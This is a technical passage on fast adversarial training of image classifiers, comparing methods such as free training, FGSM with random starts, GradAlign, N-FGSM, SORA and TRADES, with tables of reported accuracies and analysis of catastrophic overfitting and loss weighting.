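A larger $K$ makes the attack stronger and the training slower. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, trained the same network with two values of $K$ on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. With 2 steps, the network had 67.9% clean accuracy and 17.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD, after 34 hours of training. With 7 steps, it had 59.9% clean accuracy and 22.8% accuracy under the same attack, after 86 hours.

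### The cost of the attack

Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary training update. Training with $K$ steps therefore takes $K+1$ forward and backward passes per update, which is 8 for the CIFAR-10 settings above and 41 for the MNIST ones. Shafahi and colleagues measured a slightly smaller slowdown on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training took 13 hours and 7-step PGD training took 90, a factor of 6.9. They also note that two earlier groups used 53 and 128 graphics processors (GPUs) for adversarial training on ImageNet.

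FGSM needs only one attack pass, so it would be the obvious way to save time. But FGSM training failed for the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, as its full results show:

| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Under PGD, the FGSM-trained network did even worse than the ordinary one. Yet its average loss on the examples used for training was 0.006, compared with 0.022 for the PGD-trained network, so the network with no robustness appeared to have solved its min-max problem better. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces a narrow set of examples that a network can overfit. At small $\epsilon$ the loss is often close to linear, so FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD and works reasonably well in training.

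### Free adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues reduced the computation by using each backward pass twice. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the parameters can also compute the gradient for the image with almost no extra work. Their "free" adversarial training uses the parameter gradient to update the network and the image gradient to update $\delta$, with a step of size $\epsilon$ followed by clipping.

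Each pass allows only one attack step, so the program trains on each minibatch $m$ times in a row. It also divides the number of epochs by $m$, which keeps the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training. The attack on each new minibatch starts from the $\delta$ left over from the previous one, even though that $\delta$ was computed for other images.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Minutes |
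|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, $m=2$ | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
| Free, $m=4$ | 87.8% | 41.2% | 800 |
| Free, $m=8$ | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Free, $m=10$ | 83.9% | 46.3% | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

With $m=8$, free training took about a seventh as long as PGD training and produced a network that was slightly more robust but slightly less accurate on clean images. Repetition lowers accuracy because the network sees each batch several times in a row and makes fewer passes through the data. On ImageNet, the method took two days on four GPUs and reached 40% accuracy under PGD. It is still in use, and Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) applied it to 36 image classifiers in *Defense That Attacks*.

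### FGSM with a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that free training worked mainly because its attack did not start from the unaltered image. Free training reused the perturbation from the previous batch, but there was little reason to think it would suit the new one, so they replaced it with a random perturbation. Their method draws $\delta$ at random within the $\ell_\infty$ ball, takes a single FGSM step of size $1.25\epsilon$ and clips the result. One epoch takes as long as two ordinary epochs.

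They also borrowed two techniques from a competition in fast training: a learning rate that rises and then falls once over the whole run, and reduced-precision arithmetic. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results with both techniques at $\epsilon = 8/255$, under 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start, step 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
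| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Free, $m=8$ | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the best network trained using FGSM with a random start reached 46.1% robust accuracy, 4.6 points below the 50.7% from PGD training with the same speed-ups. They conclude that FGSM training, which takes less computation, is as effective as PGD training, but their FGSM result matches only the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported for PGD.

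Training with this attack and the new techniques took 6 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy, compared with about 80 hours for the original PGD training. Seven-step PGD with the same techniques took 17 minutes to reach that level, so most of the time saved came from changes to the training schedule, arithmetic and network rather than from the attack.

Other results support the method more strongly. For small MNIST networks at $\epsilon = 0.1$, Wong and colleagues computed the exact robust accuracy, which was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. Their solver considers every allowed change, so weak testing can't explain the robustness in this case. On ImageNet at $\epsilon = 2/255$, their method reached 43.4% accuracy under PGD in 12 hours, while free training took 52 hours to reach 43.3%. Free training kept more clean accuracy, 64.4% against 60.9%.

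### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse that Croce and Hein also saw in $\ell_1$ training. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) records a case on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23 of FGSM training, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

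"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" traced the collapse to the shape of the loss around each image. FGSM finds the exact worst change if the gradient is the same throughout the ball. The paper measures how nearly this holds with gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. The cosine is 1 for a linear loss and near 0 when the gradients are unrelated. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

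FGSM training lowers the loss only at the points that FGSM reaches. A network can achieve this either by becoming robust or by bending the loss so that FGSM steps past the region of high loss. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) tested a collapsed network, trained at $\epsilon = 8/255$, against FGSM steps of other sizes. Its accuracy was high for steps of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. An attack with small steps stops at the loss peak between the original image and the training point, while a full FGSM step lands beyond that peak.

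Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same collapse even in a small network with one convolutional layer and four filters, the small patterns of weights that such a layer slides across an image. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find a comparable filter in deep networks.

The collapse is easy to detect. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues run 5-step PGD on a single minibatch of training images and stop training if accuracy has suddenly dropped. In their table, stopping early preserved 38.9% robust accuracy, but it gave up the rest of the training and lowered clean accuracy by 14 points.

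### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues believed that the random start helps by adding variety. Without it, FGSM moves every value by exactly $\epsilon$, so the network never trains on the interior of the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by changing 10-step PGD training so that every value moved by $-\epsilon$ or $\epsilon$, which excluded interior points. The network had 50.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training.

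They argue that the random start helps because it makes the change shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. For a uniform start and a step of size $\alpha$ up to $2\epsilon$, the root-mean-square change per pixel value after clipping is

$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{3}}$$

With $\epsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 10$, the root-mean-square perturbation per pixel after a random start is 7.1, compared with 8 for plain FGSM. With $\alpha = 16$, the setting where training with a random start collapsed, it is exactly 8. Plain FGSM with its step reduced to 7/255 should therefore do as well as the random start, and it did. With early stopping, the two methods reached 45.4% and 45.6% accuracy under PGD, while FGSM with full-sized steps reached 36.4%.

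Another explanation, from *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), is that random starts help a network recover after a collapse has begun. Training without random starts also produced a robust network if the program switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse occurred.

A random start gives only limited protection. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that it delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70 but did not prevent it. At $\epsilon = 10/255$, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found 0% accuracy under PGD even with a random start. Free training and 2-step PGD also collapsed at larger radii.

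### GradAlign

If the collapse comes from a loss of gradient alignment, training can penalise that loss directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a multiple of

$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)$$

to the training loss, where $\eta$ is a random change within the ball. The penalty depends only on the directions of the gradients and not on their size. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every radius they tried, up to 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 epochs.

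Minimising the penalty requires differentiating an expression that already contains gradients, which makes training about three times as slow as with FGSM alone. The penalty may also be unnecessary on some data. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, training with the random start collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM training did not, so the random start seemed to do harm, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat this computationally demanding experiment.

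### Training without the projection

A method called N-FGSM does almost the opposite of shortening the change. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes how it uses a stronger perturbation and drops the projection onto the ball. It adds more noise to the image before taking one FGSM step.

Suppose $\epsilon = 8$, the random start is uniform, the step is 10 and the loss gradient for a pixel is positive. If the change to that pixel starts above $-2$, as it does five times in eight, the step carries it past 8 and clipping returns it to exactly 8. A change that starts at 6 therefore moves by only 2. Without clipping, the final changes spread evenly from $-8 + 10 = 2$ to $8 + 10 = 18$. The network then trains on many different distances along the attack direction, which makes it harder to lower the loss at one distance only.

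In this example, the root-mean-square change without clipping is 11, longer than plain FGSM's 8, and N-FGSM adds even more noise, so shorter changes cannot be the only protection. The test that seemed to rule out a benefit from varied distances used a 10-step attack, so it does not show that they are useless for one-step attacks. Both shorter changes and varied distances may help, for different reasons.

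If the training attack omits the projection, the classifier trains against a stronger attacker than the min-max problem specifies, which may reduce its accuracy on clean inputs somewhat. The test attack still needs the projection because it has to stay within the allowed set.

### Adjusting the step to the curvature

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, also clips only to valid pixel values. It chooses its step size from how quickly the slope of the loss changes during the attack. Let $g$ be the gradient at the random start, $p$ its sign and $g'$ the gradient after the step. The slope in the direction $p$ is $\|g\|_1$ before the step and $p \cdot g'$ after it. If the slope falls at a steady rate over a step of size $\alpha$, it reaches zero, and the loss reaches its peak, at a distance of

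$$\frac{\alpha}{1 - p \cdot g' / \|g\|_1}$$

SORA uses a fixed 0.02 in the numerator, replaces the ratio of slopes with a running average over past batches, and caps the step at $2\epsilon$. If the slope falls to zero, the step is 0.02, or about 5/255. If it falls by half, the step is 0.04, or about 10/255. If it hardly falls, the step reaches the cap, which is 16/255 when $\epsilon = 8/255$. Each pixel value then gets its own step, drawn at random between zero and this size.

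Training already computes both gradients, so the adjustment takes almost no extra time. The cosine between them, which Teymourian and colleagues call PertAlign, also works as a warning that accuracy under FGSM and PGD may be about to separate. In one CIFAR-10 run, it began to fall about 50 batches before the two visibly separated.

Teymourian and colleagues used the same SORA settings for every dataset. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, SORA reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 35.5% under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM reached 74.9% and 1.9%. The difference was smaller on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where SORA reached 57.3% and 18.6% and N-FGSM reached 49.4% and 15.5%. The other methods also ran with fixed settings, taken from earlier work, so this comparison mostly tests how well those settings carry over to new data. But the researchers also searched for better settings for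 the other methods and report finding none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets.

They attribute the method's success to both varying the steps and choosing them well, but their tests on PathMNIST mainly support the choice of step size. Removing the adaptive step reduced accuracy under 10-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random draw for each pixel value reduced it only to 45.4%.

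### Changing the loss instead of the attack

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, leave the attack alone and replace the loss in the parameter update. Write $f$ for the list of class scores on the clean image, $f'$ for the scores on the attacked image, and $L(f)$ for the cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, and its curvature is never more than one half, so

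$$L(f') \le L(f) + (f'-f)\cdot\nabla_f L(f) + \tfrac{1}{4}\|f'-f\|_2^2$$

Training minimises the right-hand side. Suppose there are two classes and an attack changes the scores from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, with the first class correct. The loss on the attacked image is 1.31, and the bound is $0.31 + 0.54 + 0.50 = 1.35$. The bound includes the clean loss and penalises any large change in the scores, even one that does little harm on its own.

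The inequality holds for the change that the attack found, which may not be the worst one, so it cannot make up for a poor attack. You and Lee tested it with several attacks on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$. One of them, the method of *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, is FGSM that starts each attack from changes saved in earlier epochs.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with the bound | Hours without the bound |
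|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 76.0% | 41.4% | 42.8% | 0.30 |
| FGSM, random start | 84.3% | 43.3% | 38.5% | 0.86 |
| N-FGSM | 81.2% | 45.2% | 47.0% | 0.58 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 82.9% | 45.8% | 47.3% | 3.02 |
| FGSM, stored starts | 81.5% | 48.4% | 48.4% | 0.89 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.5% | 48.3% | 49.9% | 2.34 |

The bound helps most of these methods by one or two points but makes FGSM with a random start much worse. You and Lee suggest that the bound smooths the loss around examples that are misleading to begin with. The bound also tends to reduce clean accuracy, by 1.3 points for PGD training. Moving gradually from the bound to the usual loss avoided this drop. PGD training then reached 82.8% clean accuracy and 49.0% under AutoAttack, both better than without the bound.

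In the table, GradAlign took longer than 10-step PGD and was less robust, so it had no advantage at this radius. Stored starts matched PGD in well under half the time, though the program must keep a change for every training image. The times partly reflect differences in code, since N-FGSM and FGSM with a random start need the same number of passes but their times differ by half. You and Lee tested the most robust version saved during each run, so the table would not show a collapse late in training.

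### Attacking only some of the images

Another way to save time is to attack fewer images. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) run 10-step PGD on a quarter of each minibatch and also train on clean versions of all its images. They favour images near a class boundary by making an image's chance of selection inversely proportional to the size of the gap between the score of its true class and the highest score among the other classes. For the first two epochs they select images at random, because a new network's scores mean little.

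On CIFAR-10, this network had an accuracy of 79.3% on clean images and 40.3% under 40-step PGD, compared with 78.7% and 38.0% when every image was attacked. Attacking a random quarter of the images gave 71.3% and 30.2%, which suggests that the choice of images matters. A rule that favours images whose parameter gradients point in the same direction as the batch average gave 73.5% and 32.2%.

Based on the number of passes, the method should take roughly a third as long as full PGD training. It actually took 199 minutes, compared with 256 for full PGD, a saving of 22% that Ye and colleagues describe as nearly a twofold reduction. Their robustness figures also need confirmation. An ordinarily trained network kept 11.6% accuracy under their PGD test, where such networks usually score close to zero, so the test may be weak. They list AutoAttack as one of their tests but report no results from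 it.

### When the attack depends on the parameters

All the methods above treat the attacked image as fixed when they update the parameters. Because the attack's result $\delta^*(\theta)$ depends on the parameters, the full gradient of the training loss has a second term:

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y) + \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial \delta_i}\,\frac{\partial \delta_i^*}{\partial \theta}$$

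Danskin's theorem removes this term when the attack finds the unique maximum of the defender's own loss. Otherwise, as in the non-zero-sum game of Robey and colleagues, the term may matter. The task is then a bi-level problem, in which the defender minimises one function subject to $\delta^*$ solving a separate problem that depends on $\theta$.

When an attack uses the sign of the gradient, as FGSM and PGD do, a tiny change in the parameters usually flips no signs. The attack then returns exactly the same $\delta$ from the same start, so the extra term is zero even if the attack is far from the maximum. The ordinary update therefore uses the correct derivative at almost every point. But that derivative does not account for the jumps in $\delta$ when signs flip, so the update ignores how it may change the next attack.

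Fast-BAT, a bi-level method from 2022, avoids the sign. Its attacker maximises a linear approximation of the loss around a starting point $z$, minus a quadratic penalty for moving away from $z$. The solution is one ordinary gradient step followed by the projection:

$$\delta^*(\theta) = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(z + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+z, y)\Big)$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This result varies smoothly with $\theta$ except where a value just reaches a limit, so the program can compute the extra term, called the implicit gradient.

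Only pixel values whose changes are strictly inside the limit contribute to the implicit gradient. Suppose the limit is 8 and the gradient step proposes changing one pixel value by 5 and another by 11. The projection leaves the 5 alone and clips the 11 to 8. If a small change in the parameters $\theta$ raises the proposals to 5.1 and 11.1, the results are 5.1 and 8. The second change stays at 8 because its constraint is active, meaning that the limit holds it in place, so its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is zero.

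For those values, the derivative is $1/\lambda$ times the rate at which the image gradient changes with the parameters. That rate is a second derivative of the loss, so the correction requires extra computation, as GradAlign does. If the attack pushes nearly every value to its limit, few terms remain and the correction is small.

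## Weighing the clean loss against the adversarial loss

Mądry and colleagues updated their networks on attacked images only. Many other versions of adversarial training keep the unaltered images in the loss as well:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[(1-w)\,L(\theta, x, y) + w\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The mixing weight $w$ is the share of the loss that goes to adversarial inputs. Setting $w = 0$ gives ordinary training, and $w = 1$ gives the min-max problem.

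### Converting the symbols

Papers write this mixture in different ways. Goodfellow and colleagues put a weight $\alpha$ on the clean term and set it to 0.5. They tried no other value because their first guess worked well enough. Kannan and colleagues add the two terms without weights, which also amounts to $w = 0.5$, and say that this worked better for them than solving the min-max problem literally.

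Kurakin and colleagues control the number of adversarial images separately from their weight. They replace $k$ of the $m$ images in a minibatch with adversarial versions and minimise

$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}} L + \lambda \sum_{\text{adversarial}} L\Big)$$

With $m = 32$, $k = 16$ and $\lambda = 0.3$, half the images are adversarial, but they have only 4.8 of the total weight of 20.8, so $w$ is 0.23. The radius epsilon varies from image to image, because networks trained at one fixed epsilon became robust only to that epsilon. Half the adversarial images have an epsilon below about 5, so strong attacks have a weight even lower than 0.23.

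The weights on the two losses differ across recent papers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) weighted them equally when training small models to study why adversarial examples exist. Ye and colleagues add $\lambda$ times the clean loss to the adversarial loss, and Teymourian and colleagues leave the clean loss out.

| Source | Original notation | $w$ |
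|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | $\alpha = 0.5$ on the clean term | 0.5 |
| Kurakin and colleagues, 2016 | $\lambda = 0.3$, 16 of 32 images adversarial | 0.23 |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | adversarial term only | 1 |
| Kannan and colleagues, 2018 | sum of both terms | 0.5 |
| Gorton and Lewis, 2025 | $\alpha = 0.5$ on the clean term | 0.5 |
| Ye and colleagues, 2025 | $\lambda$ on the clean term | $1/(1+\lambda)$ |
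| Teymourian and colleagues, 2026 | adversarial term only | 1 |

### What the mixture optimises

The clean term does not depend on $\delta$, so the attack works as before, but the defender's goal changes. In the min-max problem, an attacker alters every input. The mixture is the expected loss when the attacker alters each input with probability $w$.

Mixing in the clean loss weakens the guarantee from a low loss. A mixed loss of $M$ implies only that the worst-case loss averages at most $M/w$, where $w$ is the weight on the adversarial loss. With $M = 0.07$, attacks can succeed on at most about 10% of images when $w = 1$ and about 20% when $w = 0.5$.

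Kurakin and colleagues varied the number of adversarial images per minibatch on ImageNet. The values of $w$ in this table are based on the assumption that they kept $\lambda$ at 0.3.

| Adversarial images out of 32 | $w$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a one-step attack, $\epsilon = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 78.2% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 78.3% | 65.8% |
| 8 | 0.09 | 78.1% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 0.23 | 77.6% | 75.4% |
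| 24 | 0.47 | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 1 | 76.3% | 75.8% |

A weight of 0.04 produced most of the improvement without reducing clean accuracy. Going beyond 16 adversarial images lowered clean accuracy by another 1.3 points and barely improved robustness. But these networks only had to resist a one-step attack, and doing so conflicts little with clean accuracy, so the table is weak evidence about the weight that PGD training needs.

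### Why equal weights do not mean equal influence

A linear classifier shows how much each term contributes to an update. Let the score be $v \cdot x + b$, the label $y$ be $1$ or $-1$, and the margin be $m = y(v \cdot x + b)$, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the worst $\ell_\infty$ change of radius $\epsilon$ lowers the margin by exactly $\epsilon \|v\|_1$, where $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

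Suppose an image has a margin of 2 and the attack cuts it to 0.5. The clean loss is 0.127 and the adversarial loss is 0.474. Training follows the slope of the loss, which has size $1/(1+e^m)$ at margin $m$, or 0.119 for the clean image and 0.378 for the attacked one. With a weight of $w = 0.5$ on the adversarial loss, that loss contributes $0.378/(0.119 + 0.378)$, or about 76%, of the combined slope. The two losses would contribute equally at $w = 0.24$.

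The balance also shifts during training, even if $w$ stays the same. Suppose the attack always lowers the margin by 1.5. The adversarial term then supplies 62% of the pull at a clean margin of 0, early in training, and 82% at a clean margin of 6, later on. At a margin of 6 both pulls are tiny, so images with large clean margins hardly affect the update, attacked or not.

The adversarial term also pulls every weight in $v$ towards zero, because an attack changes the classifier's output less when the weights are smaller. In ordinary training, an image increases a positive weight $v_i$ whenever $y x_i$ is positive, which means the pixel supports the correct label. At $w = 1$, the image increases the weight only if $y x_i$ exceeds $\epsilon$. In the example with $w = 0.5$, the threshold is $0.76\epsilon$, which is $\epsilon$ times the adversarial share of the pull. A higher $w$ therefore makes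 the classifier rely less on pixels that carry only weak evidence.

An attack on a deep network doesn't reduce the margin by the same amount on every image, but the slope of the loss still depends on the margin in the same way. If the network mislabels half of its attacked images, its margins on those images are negative, which is where the loss is steepest.

### TRADES: penalising changes in the prediction

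Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from errors instead of losses. A classifier can fail on an image in two ways. It may mislabel the unaltered image, or it may label that image correctly but change its answer under some allowed change. No image falls into both groups, so

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

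In one example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, in stripes of width $\epsilon$ whose labels alternate. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but every input lies within $\epsilon$ of a stripe with the other label, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is more robust, with a natural error of 50% and no boundary error.

Neither error has a useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replace both with a smoother loss. For two classes, let the sign of a score $f(x)$ give the predicted class, and let $\phi$ be a loss such as the hinge loss, $\phi(a) = \max(0, 1-a)$. If a change to $x'$ flips the prediction, $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ have opposite signs. Their product is then negative, and $\phi$ of that product is at least 1. The average of the largest such value is therefore an upper bound on the boundary error. This gives

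$$R_{\text{rob}} - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi - R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Here $R_{\text{rob}}$ is the robust error and $R^*_{\text{nat}}$ is the lowest natural error any classifier could reach. $R_\phi$ is the average of $\phi(f(x)y)$, and $R^*_\phi$ is its minimum. The function $\psi$ depends on $\phi$, and for the hinge loss $\psi^{-1}(u) = u$. The inequality holds for every positive $\lambda$, because dividing by $\lambda$ does not change the sign of the product.

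Zhang and colleagues prove that the bound is as tight as possible for one that must hold for all distributions and all classifiers, but it may still be loose on real data. They tested it on a network that separates the digits 1 and 3 in MNIST and described the differences between the bound's two sides as very small. The differences were about 0.006, but the robust error was also about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it bounds.

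The training method they derive from it is TRADES. With $\beta = 1/\lambda$, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta\,\max_{x'} D\big(f(x), f(x')\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the predictions for the clean and altered images. Zhang and colleagues write it as a cross-entropy, and Teymourian and colleagues describe it as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predictions agree.

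The bound motivates this objective but does not apply to it. In the bound, $\lambda$ divides the scores inside the loss, while in the training objective it scales the whole penalty. The training objective also omits $\psi^{-1}$ and extends the two-class argument to many classes, a step that Zhang and colleagues call heuristic.

For each minibatch, TRADES works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every image.
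2. Take a gradient-sign step that increases $D$ and project onto the allowed set. Repeat this $K$ times (10 on CIFAR-10).
3. Update the parameters using the clean loss plus $\beta$ times $D$ at the final images.

The noise in the first step is necessary. At the clean image the two predictions are identical, so the difference between them is at its minimum and has zero gradient. An attack that started there would never move, just like the attack on the loss $\theta\delta^2$ that starts at $\delta = 0$. The ordinary loss usually has a nonzero gradient at the clean image, so an attack on it can usually start there. Very little noise is enough, since the sign step ignores the size of the gradient.

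### How beta changes the two accuracies

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 0.031$ (about 8/255) and tested them with 20-step PGD:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As $\beta$ increases, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 increased robust accuracy by 11.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8, while raising it from 3 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 1.0 point and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1. On MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.1$, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only about a quarter of a point, probably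 because the task is easier.

The published network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy. With their wide network design and under the same attack, TRADES reached 88.6% and 49.1% at $\beta = 1$, slightly better on both measures. At $\beta = 6$ it reached 84.9% and 56.6%, which is 2.4 points less clean accuracy and 9.6 points more robust accuracy than the published network. A TRADES entry also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which attackers could see only the predicted labels.

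In the same comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on a mix of clean and adversarial losses, following Kurakin and colleagues. It reached 85.3% clean and 45.9% robust accuracy, both lower than the published min-max network's. The comparison is loose because their own rerun of min-max training reached only 85.5% clean accuracy. Still, adding the clean loss did not visibly improve clean accuracy.

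### Why beta and w are not interchangeable

The mixed loss can take the same form as TRADES, as a clean loss plus a penalty:

$$(1-w)\,L(x) + w\,L(x') = L(x) + w\,\big[L(x') - L(x)\big]$$

The coefficients $w$ and $\beta$ weight different penalties. The mixture penalises a rise in the loss, which depends on the true label, whereas TRADES penalises any difference from the clean prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

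Suppose there are two classes and the network gives the true class of an unaltered image a probability of 0.2. One allowed change lowers this to 0.05 and another raises it to 0.6. The attack in mixed training picks the first change because it raises the loss. The KL divergence is 0.14 for the first change and 0.33 for the second, so TRADES picks the second. It therefore trains the network to resist a change that would have corrected its mistake.

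The penalties also treat clean images differently. In the earlier example, with margins of 2 and 0.5, the KL penalty brings the predictions closer together by pulling the attacked margin up with a slope of 0.26 and pushing the clean margin down with a slope of 0.16. The clean loss pulls the clean margin up with a slope of only 0.12, so even at $\beta = 1$ the net effect on that margin, taken alone, is downward. TRADES can therefore reduce its loss partly by becoming less confident on clean images, whereas the mixture never lowers a clean margin directly.

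Finally, $w$ cannot exceed 1, and at $w = 1$ the labels still count in full. $\beta$ has no upper limit, and raising it makes the labels matter less and less. In the striped example, a very large $\beta$ leads to the classifier that always gives the same answer. No value of $\beta$ reproduces the min-max problem, and no formula converts one weight into the other.

### Logit pairing and weights for individual images

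A loss can also contain both a mixture weight and a penalty weight. In adversarial logit pairing, Kannan and colleagues set $w = 0.5$ in the mixture and add a penalty on the distance between the class scores (logits) of each clean image and its attacked version. The attack still raises the loss on the true label, unlike in TRADES. On MNIST, varying the penalty weight between 0.2 and 1 made little difference. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, weights above 2 did not help.

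Adding pairing to the mixture raised accuracy under white-box PGD from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN. On ImageNet, accuracy under the strongest of several white-box attacks rose from 3.9% to 27.9%, although stronger attacks later removed nearly all of this gain. Kannan and colleagues also found that pairing random clean images, usually of different classes, produced high accuracy under attack on MNIST and SVHN, even though this training used no attacked images. They suspected that it taught the network to give smaller scores, which may have made the attacks less effective without making the network much more robust.

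Other methods give each image its own weight. Misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), from 2020, trains on attacked images and adds a penalty like the one in TRADES. It multiplies this penalty by $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the true class on the clean image, so images that the network already gets wrong count most. An image with $p = 0.9$ gets 10% of the full penalty, and one with $p = 0.2$ gets 80%.

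The selection method of Ye and colleagues also amounts to weighting images. It averages the adversarial loss over the selected quarter of a minibatch and the clean loss over all of it, so each selected image's adversarial loss counts four times as much as in an average over the whole minibatch. With $\lambda = 1$, the effective $w$ is 0.8 for a selected image and 0 for any other, although the minibatch as a whole has $w = 0.5$. The method rarely selects an image that the network mislabels with great confidence, because such an image is far from the class boundary, whereas MART gives it almost the full penalty.

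### Batch normalisation when clean and adversarial images share a batch

Batch normalisation complicates any mixture of the clean and adversarial losses. For each internal signal of the network, it subtracts the mean over the minibatch and divides by the standard deviation. During training it also keeps running averages of these statistics, which the network uses at test time.

Attacked images have different statistics from clean ones. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) compares the running means and variances of networks trained on each kind alone and finds clear differences. Suppose a signal has a standard deviation of 1 on both kinds but a mean of 0 on clean images and 1 on attacked ones. A minibatch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12. After normalisation, the clean images average $-0.45$ and the attacked ones $0.45$,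 and the next layer has to handle both with the same weights.

Changing $w$ does not fix this, because the statistics depend on how many images of each kind are in the minibatch, not on their weight in the loss. In Kurakin and colleagues' minibatches, adversarial images make up half of the images used to compute the statistics but have only 23% of the weight in the loss.

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, found that removing the clean images from training on ImageNet raised the robustness of networks with batch normalisation by 18.3%. Networks trained on both clean and adversarial images were also much more robust when each type had its own normalisation statistics than when they shared them. This suggests that the shared statistics, rather than the clean loss itself, caused much of the harm. It may also help to explain why Kannan and colleagues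 reached only 3.9% on ImageNet with mixed minibatches.

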